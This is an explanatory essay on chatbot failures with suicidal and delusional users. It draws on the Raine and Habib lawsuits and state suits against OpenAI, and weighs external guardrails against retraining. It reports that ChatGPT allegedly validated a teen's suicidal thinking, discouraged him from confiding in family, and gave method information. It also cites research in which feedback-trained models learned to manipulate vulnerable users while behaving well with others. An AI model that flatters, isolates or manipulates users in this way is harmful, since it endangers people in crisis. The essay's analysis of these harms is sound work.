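# Fixing chatbot crisis failures: external guardrails or a retrained model

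## What went wrong in the crisis cases, and where a fix can be applied

A chatbot such as OpenAI's ChatGPT runs on a large language model, a program that learns how text continues from a large amount of text. Its developer then trains it further to answer questions and hold a conversation. People use these products for schoolwork and recipes, but they also bring them suicidal thoughts and beliefs that have lost touch with reality. According to OpenAI's data for 2025, which the Hindustan Times cites in *From murders to suicides*, 0.15% of users have conversations in any given week with explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent. For a product with 900 million users, that is about 1.35 million people a week.

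Some users died by suicide or had psychotic episodes after long chatbot conversations, and some of them or their families have sued. The litigation has since widened. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) counts eight state attorneys general and five sets of private plaintiffs who filed complaints against OpenAI in one week of October 2026, on a range of grounds.

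Developers have responded partly by adding safeguards around the model, such as programs that scan messages for signs of suicide risk, hotline notices and reminders to take a break. They have also retrained the model to answer differently. Critics of the safeguards say they leave in place the tendencies that caused the harm, while developers say no single fix is enough. Judging between these views requires knowing fairly precisely what went wrong and where in the product. The first of the wrongful-death suits, *Raine v. OpenAI*, is useful here because the plaintiffs quantified what OpenAI's own monitoring detected.

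### The Raine case

Adam Raine, a high school student in California, died by suicide on April 11, 2025, at age 16. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued that August (*Complaint*, 2025) and later replaced that filing with a *First Amended Complaint*. The account that follows consists of their allegations, and their lawyers chose the chat excerpts behind it.

Adam began using ChatGPT regularly for homework in September 2024. By late fall he was writing about loneliness and numbness, and ChatGPT explored his feelings without suggesting that he see a mental health professional. In December he wrote that the thought of suicide calmed him, and ChatGPT answered that many anxious people find comfort in such thoughts. From January 2025 it answered questions about suicide methods, sometimes adding crisis resources (a hotline, text line or similar route to human help). In March and early April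 he told it about four suicide attempts and sent photographs of injuries. ChatGPT replied sympathetically, at times advised medical attention, and continued the conversation. When he talked about letting his family find out, it discouraged him. In his last days it discussed his plan approvingly and offered to help with a note, and on the last night it answered a technical question about a photograph he sent.

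The parents blame the design of GPT-4o, the model that ran ChatGPT at the time. They point to its memory of personal details, its human-like manner and its sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of truth or the users' own interests. They also point to OpenAI's written rules for its models, which called for outright refusal on self-harm until May 2024. The new version told the model to give users space "to feel heard and understood" and not to quit the conversation. In February 2025 OpenAI left self-harm off its list of disallowed content, a change that Time also reported. The Raines are seeking damages and product changes, including age verification and parental controls (Los Angeles Times, 2025).

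OpenAI filed its answer on November 25, 2025. Its lawyers wrote that the full chat history shows the death "was not caused by ChatGPT" (quoted in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide*, 2025). They said Adam had told the chatbot that he had had recurring suicidal thoughts for several years before he used it and that he had repeatedly reached out to people he trusted, the latter according to MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025). The lawyers attributed the harm, in whole or in part, to his "misuse" of the product. According to Gizmodo, they were referring to terms that required him to have a parent's permission and that forbid using ChatGPT for self-harm or getting around its safety measures. OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) adds that the original complaint quoted selectively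 and that the company gave the court the transcripts under seal.

OpenAI's lawyers and Adam's parents draw opposite conclusions from the same exchanges. The lawyers say that Adam disguised his intentions to get past the warnings, as The Decoder reports in *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide*. The parents say that ChatGPT first suggested an innocent reading of his questions and he merely accepted it, which, if true, would make "misuse" a poor description of what he did.

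Neither account had been tested at trial when The Washington Post (2025) published *74 suicide warnings …* that December. In February 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy's order in *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) listed the Raine suit among those to be handled jointly. Tech Justice Law's *Case Update* places the joint proceeding in the San Francisco Superior Court.

### What the counts show

OpenAI's moderation system is a classifier, a separate and usually smaller model that labels messages. It estimates the probability that each message or image belongs to a category such as self-harm. According to the Raines' figures, it flagged 377 messages in Adam's conversations for self-harm, of which 181 scored above 50% and 23 above 90%. The number flagged rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week in April 2025. The lawyers present these figures as OpenAI's real-time record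 but do not explain how they obtained them, so it is unclear whether the scores date from the conversations or from a later run of the same tool. If they come from a later run, OpenAI did not have these warnings while Adam was alive.

The parents also count 213 mentions of suicide by Adam and 1,275 by ChatGPT. The ratio is hard to interpret because a reply urging someone to call a suicide hotline would presumably count as a mention too.

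They don't say how often ChatGPT pointed to help. OpenAI says it pointed to "crisis resources and trusted individuals" more than 100 times. The Washington Post counted 74 warnings against suicide in account data from the family's lawyers, according to The Free Press Journal's *Here's What A Teen Spoke To ChatGPT*. These counts don't necessarily conflict, because a warning is different from a referral. Adam's father also saw help-line messages repeatedly in the chats, according to a New York Times report reproduced in the AI Incident Database. By both sides' accounts, then, ChatGPT pointed to help dozens of times, so a shortage of hotline messages cannot have been the main fault.

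### Five failures

"The chatbot failed" covers at least five different things in this case, and a repair for one may do nothing for another.

**Risk not detected.** Adam's parents say his final photograph scored 0% for self-harm, after months of explicit messages. In *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), published the day the Raines sued, OpenAI conceded that content sometimes gets through because the classifier underestimates its severity. The post also gives an example unrelated to suicide, in which a user who has not slept for two nights says he can drive around the clock because he is invincible. ChatGPT might treat this as play and explore the idea with him.

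**Risk was detected, but nothing was done.** If the 377 flags are genuine records from the time, the system detected risk many times and no flag stopped a conversation. In March, after Adam described preparations, the model also told him that this sounded like active suicidal ideation, yet the conversation continued. The parents note that ChatGPT would refuse to reproduce a copyrighted book, so it was able to refuse. OpenAI would dispute that nothing was done, given its hundred referrals, but the parents allege that no flag led to anything stronger than another message.

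**Harmful beliefs validated.** When Adam wrote that life is meaningless, ChatGPT replied that the mindset "makes sense in its own dark way". The same failure occurs in conversations that don't involve suicide. *Complaint* (2026), filed in San Francisco that April, alleges that GPT-4o encouraged a 53-year-old entrepreneur in the delusion that he had found a cure for sleep apnea, and told him that his work threatened a trillion-dollar industry.

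The most concrete allegation is that the chatbot gave harmful information, which is also the failure that OpenAI's rules and training most plainly aimed to prevent. OpenAI says that since early 2023 it has trained its models not to give self-harm instructions, but it concedes that this training can weaken in long conversations.

**The chatbot steered the user away from other people.** After Adam described a difficult talk with his mother, ChatGPT called it "wise" to avoid opening up to her about this kind of pain. It told him that his brother knew only the version of him he chose to show, while ChatGPT had seen everything. OpenAI replied that Adam had reached out to people around him, which bears on whether this isolation caused his death but doesn't change what ChatGPT wrote.

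The failures can also occur in a different order than in Raine. Lawyers for the family of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old who died by suicide, allege that ChatGPT led him unprompted into philosophical conversations that convinced him death was freedom (IT-Online, *New lawsuits allege OpenAI negligence*, 2026). They say he was healthy and had no history of mental illness. If their account is accurate, validation came first, and for some time his own messages may have given a detector little or no sign of risk.

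### The path of one message

Suppose a user writes, three hours into a late-night conversation, that nobody would miss her. A full system would handle her message roughly as follows, though products order the steps differently and many lack some of them.

An input classifier scores the message. It might score the message low if it reads only that message, and high if it reads the whole conversation. A router then picks which model answers. It may choose a reasoning model, which is trained to work through a problem in text before it answers. The product next assembles everything the model will read: the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), any stored notes about the user, the conversation so far, and the new message.

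The model then writes a reply based on that assembled text and its weights, the numbers set by training. Training also gives the model dispositions, which are stable tendencies to respond in certain ways, such as agreeing with the user. Retraining is further training that changes the weights and therefore the dispositions they store. In these cases it is mostly post-training, the stage after the model has learned from general text.

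An output filter, usually another classifier, checks the reply and can block it. OpenAI describes such a filter, with stronger settings for minors and logged-out users. The interface may add a hotline banner or a reminder to take a break. Finally, people may review the conversation, usually afterward. In August 2025, OpenAI was sending conversations to human reviewers when it detected users planning to harm others, but it did not refer self-harm cases to the police, citing privacy. It has since begun notifying parents about their teenagers' use. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) announced that adults would soon be able to name a trusted contact.

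Everything on this path that acts on a conversation without changing the model's weights is an external guardrail. The table places the main proposals.

| Stage | Proposed fix | What sets it off | Failures it could reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input classifier | Lower thresholds; scoring whole conversations | Runs on every message | Risk not detected |
| Router | Sending the user to a reasoning model | A flag | Nothing done; the other model may also validate less or withhold harmful information |
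| System prompt and memory | Crisis instructions; a note of earlier risk | Always present | All five in part, if the model follows the text |
| Trained model | Retraining against sycophancy and for crisis response | Always present | All five in part; it cannot alert anyone by itself |
| Output filter | Blocking dangerous replies | A flagged reply | Harmful information; validation if the filter can recognize it |
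| Interface | Hotline banner; break reminder | A flag, or elapsed time | Nothing done; isolation, if the user follows the notice |
| Human review | Reviewers; alerts to parents or a trusted contact | Usually a flag | Nothing done; isolation |

The third column matters as much as the first. Most guardrails act only after a classifier flags a message, so they fail whenever the classifier misses one. In a case like the one Habib's family alleges, the flag may come late or never. A better classifier would not have helped when the existing one had already flagged Adam's messages and nothing followed. Those flags needed a response, and only the product or people can take some actions. A language model, however well trained, cannot notify a parent unless the developer has built a way to do so.

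It is harder to decide where to fix validation and isolation. A filter can recognize instructions for self-harm in a single reply. But a sentence of agreement or a promise to keep listening is usually harmless on its own and causes harm over hundreds of exchanges, so a filter would have to judge how the whole conversation has drifted. The argument for changing the model looks strongest for these two failures, at least before any test results come in.

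### Where the line blurs

Hotline messages are easy to misclassify because they can come from a guardrail or from the model itself. A banner added by the interface is a guardrail, but when ChatGPT itself directs a suicidal user to 988, the American crisis line, it does so because of its training. OpenAI states that it built this referral into the model's behavior. Many of the referrals that OpenAI counts in the Raine case may therefore have come from a trained disposition in the same weights as the tendency to agree.

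System prompts are guardrails by the definition above, since they don't change the weights, but they work only if the model follows them. An instruction to challenge false beliefs has to overcome any tendency to agree that remains from training, and a model that follows its safety training less reliably late in a conversation might also follow its instructions less reliably. A change to OpenAI's written rules reaches users only when the developer trains a model on it, which is retraining, or puts it into a prompt, which is a guardrail. The Raines treat every such change as a reprogramming.

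Memory notes also leave the weights unchanged, and they can help or harm. A note that a user has spoken of suicide would let a new conversation start with that warning, and OpenAI says it is researching how to make its safeguards hold across several conversations. The Raines allege that ChatGPT's memory recorded that Adam was 16 and that he called the chatbot his "primary lifeline", and that ChatGPT used stored information to make its replies more engaging.

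Replacing one model with another counts as retraining, even though it changes no existing weights, because the new model's dispositions come from training and apply to every message, whether or not anything has flagged it. In August 2025, for example, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default in place of GPT-4o and reported over 25% fewer "non-ideal" responses in mental health emergencies, by its own measure. Routing counts as a guardrail. The second model may be just as different from the first, but a user reaches it only if the router sends her there, and the old model still answers everyone else.

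## The case for changing the model itself

OpenAI usually answers the lawsuits with a list of safeguards. When Oregon sued in November 2026, its spokesperson Drew Pusateri mentioned parental controls, break reminders and age-appropriate protections in the model, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Oregon AG sues OpenAI, claims company knowingly endangers teens* (2026). Critics reply that most such measures leave the model's own behavior as it was. Their argument, pieced together from court filings, press statements and research papers, runs as follows:

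1. The harm came from a trained tendency to agree with users and keep them talking.
2. External guardrails act only when they recognize a sign of danger.
3. The tendency also shapes conversations that contain no such sign.
4. Guardrails therefore leave the cause of the harm in place, and the developer has to change the model.

### Who makes the argument

Arizona's attorney general, Kris Mayes, nearly sums up the case for changing the model when she alleges that OpenAI gave ChatGPT "a trained tendency toward agreement that overwhelms existing safety guardrails". RadarOnline's *OpenAI Hit With Lawsuit From 8 States* (2026) quotes the allegation from her press release. She and the attorneys general of Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in a court of their own state on October 14, 2026. Her complaint says OpenAI concealed features that make the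 chatbot "extraordinarily agreeable" and "uniquely sycophantic", according to Fox 10 Phoenix's *Arizona sues OpenAI over ChatGPT safety concerns and consumer fraud*.

Saying that a tendency to agree "overwhelms" guardrails is slightly different from the numbered argument. That tendency can do harm in a conversation where nothing sets off a guardrail. It can also do harm after a guardrail has responded, if the model continues as before, which is roughly what Adam Raine's parents describe. But this can happen only if the guardrail relies on the model's cooperation, as a system prompt does, because a filter that ends the conversation stops even a very agreeable model.

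The other attorneys general use similar language. KIVI-TV's *OpenAI deceived parents about ChatGPT safety, Idaho lawsuit claims* quotes Idaho's allegation that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be "overly agreeable, accommodating, and to feign human compassion and connection". All eight states allege that an agreeable, engaging design wins users' trust and that the chatbot then reinforces delusions, according to the Reuters account in Report's *8 US states sue OpenAI, claiming ChatGPT harms young users* (2026). Oregon's complaint objects to "sycophantic responses calculated to tell users exactly what they want to hear", according to excerpts in Freedom Bunker's *Oregon Hits OpenAI With $2 Billion Lawsuit That Cites Chilling Chats* (2026). Before any of these suits, 42 attorneys general had written to the main AI companies about "sycophantic and delusional" outputs and cited at least six deaths,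 according to ConsumerAffairs' *Attorneys general press AI companies over chatbot safety lapses*. No court had established the states' allegations when Geo News published *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026).

Lawyers for private plaintiffs focus more on what happens to a particular person over time. Tech Justice Law (2026), an advocacy group that represents several families, announced three more suits in October. Its founding director, Meetali Jain, said that in each one "ChatGPT turned a user's deepest needs against them".

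Some psychiatrists and AI researchers make a similar case in academic papers. Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson, Spens and colleagues, in *Technological folie à deux* (2025), describe a feedback loop between a chatbot that tends to agree and a person whose illness makes false beliefs hard to correct. The person voices a belief, the chatbot affirms it and builds on it, and the person comes back with a firmer version. They argue that current safety measures don't address risks that build up this way. This suggests that harm can occur without any alarming message, though how often it does is unclear from their argument.

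### Where the tendency came from

The claim that training produced the tendency to agree has good support, some of it from OpenAI.

After a model has learned from general text, developers typically train it on ratings. The model writes answers, a scoring system rates them, and training adjusts the weights to make highly rated answers more likely. If people give high ratings to answers that agree with them, the model learns to agree. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong, Korbak and colleagues, 2023) found sycophancy in all five chat assistants tested, across several kinds of task. In existing data on human preferences, people were more likely to choose an answer that matched the user's views, and sometimes chose a well-written sycophantic answer over a correct one.

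OpenAI saw an example of this after it updated GPT-4o on April 25, 2025. According to its report *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version not only flattered users but also validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them toward impulsive actions. OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals (scores of the kind just described) at once, and the balance among them shapes the result. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. OpenAI believes that this and some other changes, each of which had looked useful alone, together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

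OpenAI's checks before release missed the problem. Its offline tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and went ahead because the trial users were pleased. It later called this the wrong decision. Because sycophancy pleases users, a trial that measures whether they like a model is badly suited to detecting it.

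OpenAI then fixed the problem in two stages. Late on Sunday, April 27, it edited the system prompt to reduce the behavior, and on Monday it began restoring an earlier version of the model. The edited prompt was an external guardrail, and OpenAI evidently didn't think it was enough, which supports the critics' argument.

The April update can't explain the Raine case, however, because Adam died two weeks before its release. Any sycophancy he encountered came from an earlier version of GPT-4o, and the rollback also restored an earlier version. The update shows how training can strengthen sycophancy, but undoing it did not remove whatever the Raines complain of.

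OpenAI also describes a mistake, whereas the states allege a plan. Mayes alleges that OpenAI engineered ChatGPT to maximize compulsive use among minors. Intent hardly matters to the choice between guardrails and retraining, since the tendency does the same harm either way. It could affect the penalties, because Oregon wants a fine for each willful violation, as Freedom Bunker reports.

The claim that training taught the model to keep people talking has less support. A thumbs-up rewards a pleasing reply, which may or may not lengthen the conversation. Oregon's complaint quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that people "rely on ChatGPT too much", but that does not show that the company trained the model to make them dependent.

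Still, training on user ratings could teach a model to manipulate users, which is worse than flattery. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll, Narang and colleagues trained language models on feedback from simulated users. Even when only 2% of those users were open to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving properly with everyone else. Simulated users differ greatly from ChatGPT's real ones, so this is only evidence that such manipulation can happen. If it happened in a real product, average test scores would barely show it.

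### The Habib complaint

The lawsuit over the death of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old Lebanese student near the top of his class, is a hard case for guardrails. The following account comes from his family, mostly as reported in LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026).

For nearly three years he used ChatGPT occasionally, for homework, cameras, hiking routes and classic cars. In January 2026 he decided to read the *Meditations* of Marcus Aurelius, the Roman Stoic, and first asked ChatGPT whether Stoicism was a cult. Over the next three months, his parents allege, the chatbot steered him from Marcus Aurelius toward Nietzsche, nihilism and existentialism, and reinforced troubling ideas about life and death although his age was available to it. At about 2:10 a.m. on March 30 he asked it directly about ending his life. He died 23 days later, and his parents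 say OpenAI had alerted neither them nor the authorities.

Before March 30, a classifier screening Mathias's conversations for suicide risk would mostly have been processing a teenager's discussions of philosophy. Many students ask about nihilism or Stoic views of death, so a filter strict enough to stop his conversations would also have stopped a great many harmless ones. If those conversations changed how he saw life and death, as Tech Justice Law alleges, the damage came from how the model handled an ordinary subject over many weeks. A model with different dispositions might have answered differently from the first week.

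But the case fits the critics' argument less well than it first appears to, because a recognizable sign did eventually come, and much of what the family objects to is the lack of any response to it. "ChatGPT had twenty-three days to warn a mother, but it never did," said his mother, Soha Habib. An alert that reached her on March 30 might have saved her son without any change to the model.

Sycophancy also may not be the right name for what the family describes. A sycophantic model follows its user, but the Habibs say ChatGPT led their son, unprompted, toward ideas he hadn't asked about. His opening question was wary. Training a model to flatter less might not stop this kind of steering. Matthew Bergman, one of the family's lawyers, objects to "discussions far beyond his age and maturity", which is as much a reason to treat minors differently as to make the model less agreeable in general.

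The two other suits that Tech Justice Law announced that week may illustrate silent harm better. The plaintiffs, Mariah Hill and Garrett Works, are alive and recovering from what their lawyers call AI-induced psychosis, after months of alleged manipulation. Hill longed to communicate with a loved one who had died, and Works wanted a reliable source of information. A classifier would not flag either wish as a suicide risk. A person who is becoming delusional may never send a message like the one Mathias sent on March 30, because her delusion seems true to her.

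### Does the conclusion follow?

Even if the critics are right about the tendency and the silent conversations, the developer doesn't necessarily have to change the model. People can live with a harmful cause if something reliably blocks its effects. A gas boiler can produce carbon monoxide, but people sleep safely in the same house because a flue carries it outside. Unlike a flue, though, most crisis guardrails have to detect a problem in order to work.

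Suppose a share *s* of the harm comes after a sign a guardrail could recognize, and guardrails prevent a share *c* of that harm. Guardrails that depend on a sign then prevent *s* × *c* of all the harm, and even perfect ones can't prevent more than *s*. If retraining would prevent a share *r* of all the harm, it would be the better choice for a developer who could do only one of the two whenever *r* is larger than *s* × *c*.

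As a hypothetical example, if *s* is 0.8 and *c* is 0.9, guardrails prevent 72% of the harm, and a retrained model would have to prevent more than that. If *s* is only 0.3, even perfect guardrails prevent at most 30%. The critics are in effect claiming that *s* is low and *r* is high.

Lawsuits are a poor guide to *s*. Families and lawyers are probably more likely to connect a death with a chatbot when the chat history contains explicit messages, so cases without them may go unnoticed. *s* also depends on what counts as the harm. Mathias Habib's death came after a recognizable sign, but the beliefs that allegedly led to it came before that sign. A guardrail might therefore be good at preventing deaths but bad at preventing the state of mind that precedes them, which is what Hill and Works are suing over.

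Some guardrails are always on and don't depend on recognizing warning signs. A rule barring everyone under 18 from ChatGPT would have prevented Mathias's conversations about Nietzsche, whatever they contained, provided that the age check worked. But it would also have taken away his help with homework. A system prompt is always on too, though its effect depends on the model following it.

The argument mostly takes *r* for granted, but retraining might not remove the tendency. In experiments by Williams and colleagues, further safety training to counter manipulation helped in some settings and backfired in others, sometimes leaving subtler manipulation behind.

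The dates in the Habib case raise a similar doubt about ChatGPT. Tech Justice Law says its claims in the joint California proceeding concern the design and deployment of GPT-4o. But OpenAI had replaced GPT-4o as the default about five months before Mathias asked about Stoicism. If he was using the default model, his family's allegations concern a retrained model, and the case is evidence that replacing GPT-4o wasn't enough.

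The incidents in the states' lawsuits against OpenAI may all predate August 2026, when the company introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers with stronger protections, according to the Associated Press's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). The states respond that it is far from clear that the current version is any less dangerous.

### What the plaintiffs ask for

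In most of the private suits, the plaintiffs ask for guardrails rather than a changed model, which suggests that the critics don't all consider a changed model necessary. In their original complaint, the Raines ask for conversations to end automatically when self-harm comes up, and for hard-coded refusals of questions about methods. Plaintiffs who filed seven suits in California in November 2025 want the same kind of cutoff, plus immediate alerts to emergency contacts, according to ConsumerAffairs. The Habibs want damages and stronger safeguards for minors, including limits on children's access to ChatGPT until someone has independently verified that it is safe.

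An automatic cutoff is an external guardrail. A hard refusal is more difficult to classify, because OpenAI could either train it into the model or enforce it with a filter. Either way, it acts only on requests that the system recognizes, so it has the same limitation as a guardrail. It would not have been triggered in most of Mathias's conversations. Plaintiffs who blame months of validation are therefore asking for a remedy that would not have prevented most of it.

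Florida's demands are more mixed. Its attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued in June 2026 and said that OpenAI needed to "change their programming", as Gold (2026) reports in *Florida sues OpenAI, alleging it’s unsafe for children*. In September he asked for a temporary injunction, and WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (2026) lists the orders he wants. Some concern access and oversight, and would require OpenAI to stop offering ChatGPT to minors in Florida and to obtain independent guardrails and approval before developing new models. Others concern honesty, such as a ban on misrepresenting ChatGPT as having human attributes. Another would forbid OpenAI to let ChatGPT seek engagement through "conversation prolongation". Of all the demands in these suits, this one most directly targets a disposition, since a break reminder would hardly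 satisfy it if the model kept ending each reply with a reason to continue.

The eight states that sued in October want court orders that change how ChatGPT works, along with civil penalties and damages, according to Report. They also want to bar OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure those models are aligned with human values. That demand probably has more to do with the suits' allegations about AI agents that hacked other companies than with users in crisis.

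The states' other requests differ with each state's law, as Engadget's *Iowa, Nebraska and six other states are suing OpenAI for endangering children* explains, though the states generally want OpenAI to disclose its products' risks and stop practices they consider deceptive. Arkansas wants testing of advanced models to stop until adequate safeguards exist. Idaho asks the court to make OpenAI comply with the state's consumer protection law and cease its "dangerous activities". Iowa faults OpenAI for lacking proper warnings or restrictions, particularly for minors, according to High Plains Public Radio's *Kansas attorney general and others move to sue OpenAI in state courts* (2026). Nebraska relies partly on its Age-Appropriate Online Design Code Act, as Free Press Journal's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI, Say ChatGPT Is 'Hurting Kids'* notes. Some of the states also want OpenAI to delete data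 it allegedly took unlawfully from minors, according to Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* (2026), and Geo News adds that they want the profits OpenAI made from young users who came to harm.

Scripps News' *OpenAI faces lawsuits from 8 states over ChatGPT's impact on children* describes the states as seeking "court-ordered safeguards". An order to change how ChatGPT works could mean retraining, but if the order is loosely worded, OpenAI could try to satisfy it with more guardrails of the kind it already has.

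Oregon's complaint contains the same mismatch. The state's lawyers blame sycophantic responses for hooking users, then ask for stronger safeguards and at least $2.035 billion. Their evidence against ChatGPT for Teens includes its failure to alert parents when a young user asked about suicide or self-harm, Jefferson Public Radio reports. Such alerts are a guardrail, and making the model less agreeable would not add them.

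The reason for this may be practical. A judge can find out fairly easily whether OpenAI checks ages or alerts a parent. An order to make a model less agreeable would need a test of agreeableness and a passing score, and in April 2025 OpenAI had no such test in its own release process. The earlier letter from the 42 attorneys general asks for recall procedures, among other safeguards, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's office. A recall would take a harmful model out of use, as OpenAI did with the April update. This partly avoids the difficulty, because a regulator could order a recall without first specifying how the replacement should behave.

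## The case for several layers of safeguards

Plaintiffs who blame the model but ask for cutoffs and alerts are close to the developers' position. OpenAI and Anthropic, the maker of the chatbot Claude, train their models to respond well in a crisis but expect the training to fail sometimes, so they put other safeguards around the model. OpenAI calls this defense in depth, which means using several safeguards so that one catches what another misses.

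### Why training might not be enough

Training makes good replies more likely but doesn't guarantee them, and at ChatGPT's scale even rare failures affect many people. Suppose a retrained model responded well to 99% of the roughly 1.35 million people a week who show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. It would still fail about 13,500 people a week. The 99% assumption is fairly generous, since Anthropic reported in December 2025 that its models responded well to about 99% of single messages with a clear risk, but did so less often in longer conversations. A second safeguard that caught half of the remaining failures would reach thousands of people a week.

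Guardrails are also quicker to change. After the sycophantic update of April 2025, OpenAI edited the system prompt within about two days, before it began restoring the earlier model. Retraining takes longer, and correcting one fault can produce another. Anthropic trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to push back on users, then found in testing that the pushback could feel excessive. It reduced the pushback in Opus 4.5, and thinks that is probably why Opus did worse at changing course in conversations that might already have turned sycophantic. A crisis banner avoids this trade-off because it doesn't change the model's reply, but a system prompt may not, since it is part of every conversation.

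Outsiders can check many guardrails individually. A tester can see whether an alert arrives, but can only estimate a model's tendency to agree with users from many replies. This makes guardrails easier to write into law. California's Adam's Law, named after Adam Raine, covers crisis referrals, parental alerts and age checks, according to the Los Angeles Times' *ChatGPT's teen safeguards failed to alert parents during suicide conversations, report finds* (2026). OpenAI endorsed the law, which takes effect in July 2027.

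Developers can also use monitoring to find failures they didn't foresee in training. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes grouping conversations by topic to see how people use the product, and summarizing many interactions to find misuse that shows up only in aggregate. When the company's checks find harmful replies, staff can adjust the system prompt or change the scoring used in the next round of training. On this account, the guardrails help improve the model, which would be harder for a developer who relied on training alone.

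### Retraining as one of the layers

Neither company offers guardrails as a substitute for retraining. OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model in October 2025, and by OpenAI's own measures the new version broke the company's mental health guidelines about 65% to 80% less often, according to *OpenAI strengthens ChatGPT mental health guardrails* in Becker's Behavioral Health.

OpenAI later combined the two approaches. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short factual notes that a specially trained model writes about earlier signs of danger. ChatGPT can read these notes in a later conversation, where a request might otherwise look harmless. OpenAI keeps the notes for a limited time and uses them only for serious safety concerns. It also trained ChatGPT to use them, so this guardrail relies partly on retraining. OpenAI evaluated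 the notes separately and rated their factual accuracy 4.34 out of 5 on average. In ordinary chats, it found no meaningful user preference between replies written with and without the notes, which supports the claim that a guardrail can have few side effects.

### Anthropic's safeguards for Claude

Suppose again that a user writes late at night that nobody would miss her, this time to Claude. Claude already has a system prompt with guidance on sensitive conversations. Anthropic has also trained it through reinforcement learning, which rewards appropriate answers. The company decides what is appropriate using people's ratings and examples based on its own view of Claude's ideal character, with advice from in-house experts. The reply should show care and point her toward a helpline, a professional or someone she trusts.

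A classifier scans the conversation for possible suicidal thoughts and for fiction centered on suicide or self-harm. Anthropic's protocol on suicide and self-harm also lists conversations in which a user asks how to help someone else. If the classifier flags a conversation, the website shows a banner with crisis resources for the user's region. ThroughLine, which maintains a network of helplines in more than 170 countries, supplies these resources. In the United States, they include the 988 line and Crisis Text Line.

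The banner doesn't end the conversation. Claude can close some conversations with abusive users, but Anthropic has instructed it not to when someone may be at risk of harm, according to Tech.co's *Claude AI Can Now Terminate Dangerous Interactions*. The Raines want nearly the opposite, an automatic cutoff. *AI and Suicide Prevention* (Saltz and Leibowicz, 2026), a primer for developers and clinicians, gives a reason for Anthropic's choice: ending the conversation could abandon a person in crisis and itself do harm.

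Under the Anthropic protocol, the last layer is staff who handle concerns that reach the company some other way, such as through a report from a user or a third party. They assess how specific and imminent the risk is and decide how to respond. The protocol doesn't mention notifying relatives or emergency services.

Anthropic also requires users to be 18 or older. Users confirm this themselves when they sign up. If a user later mentions being under 18, a classifier flags the account for review, and Anthropic disables the account if the user turns out to be a minor.

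The five or six apparent layers provide fewer independent chances to help her. The system prompt and the training both work by shaping the model's reply. The banner appears only if the classifier flags something, and the response procedures begin only if somebody reports a concern. In most late-night conversations she would therefore have two chances, a good reply and a correct flag.

### OpenAI's safeguards for ChatGPT

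OpenAI's safeguards are similar, with output filters and break reminders added. The largest difference is that OpenAI may alert another person. Parents who link their account to a teenager's can receive notifications, and since May 2026 adults have been able to nominate someone to be notified. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026), if automated monitoring detects a serious risk of self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with that person. Trained reviewers then look at the case, ideally within an hour. If they agree that it is serious, the contact receives a short message saying that self-harm came up, without any of the chat.

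Alerting a trusted contact could help someone who ignores every hotline notice, but only if the user chose the contact beforehand and the contact accepted. People whom a chatbot has drawn away from family and friends may be among the least likely to set this up.

OpenAI introduced ChatGPT for Teens in August 2026. It is a collection of settings, prompts, classifiers and interface features rather than a separate model, according to the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (2026). The institute is part of Common Sense Media, an American group that campaigns for children's safety online. OpenAI says in *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) that it applies this mode automatically if it estimates that a user is under 18 or if the user gives an age between 13 and 17.

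### What other developers say they do

In a workshop primer, Saltz and Leibowicz compared the public policies of six developers as of February 2026. They warn against reading the comparison as a ranking. Partnership on AI, a nonprofit with industry members, held the workshop at OpenAI's offices. The table below condenses the comparison and adds later changes. The change for Meta comes from TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards*.

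| Developer | Stated approach to suicide and self-harm | Product safeguards | Age rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (Claude) | Supportive reply that points to human help | Classifier and crisis banner; procedures for reported concerns | 18 and over |
| DeepSeek | None in its terms of use | No public safety framework | Follows national law |
| Google (Gemini) | Redirects to crisis resources without continuing the conversation if the risk appears high | Filter for dangerous content | Parental controls at 13 and under |
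| Meta (Llama) | Bars use of its models for suicide or self-harm | Llama Guard, a classifier that other developers can choose to use | Teen safeguards; in August 2026 a New Mexico court ordered Meta to overhaul those on Facebook and Instagram, including for AI chatbots |
| OpenAI (ChatGPT) | Empathy, grounding exercises and referral to professional help | Output filters and hotlines; trusted contacts and safety summaries since May 2026 | Teen mode since August 2026, with optional parental alerts |
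| xAI (Grok) | Bars promoting harm to human life, including the user's own | Crisis resources, reportedly inconsistent | 13 and over; a mode for children |

Most of the six provide crisis resources, but they differ on whether the chatbot should keep talking. Google's stated policy is to stop and redirect the user when the risk appears high, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic want their models to stay supportive. If a person opens up to Gemini, it may therefore end the conversation at the point where ChatGPT would offer a breathing or grounding exercise.

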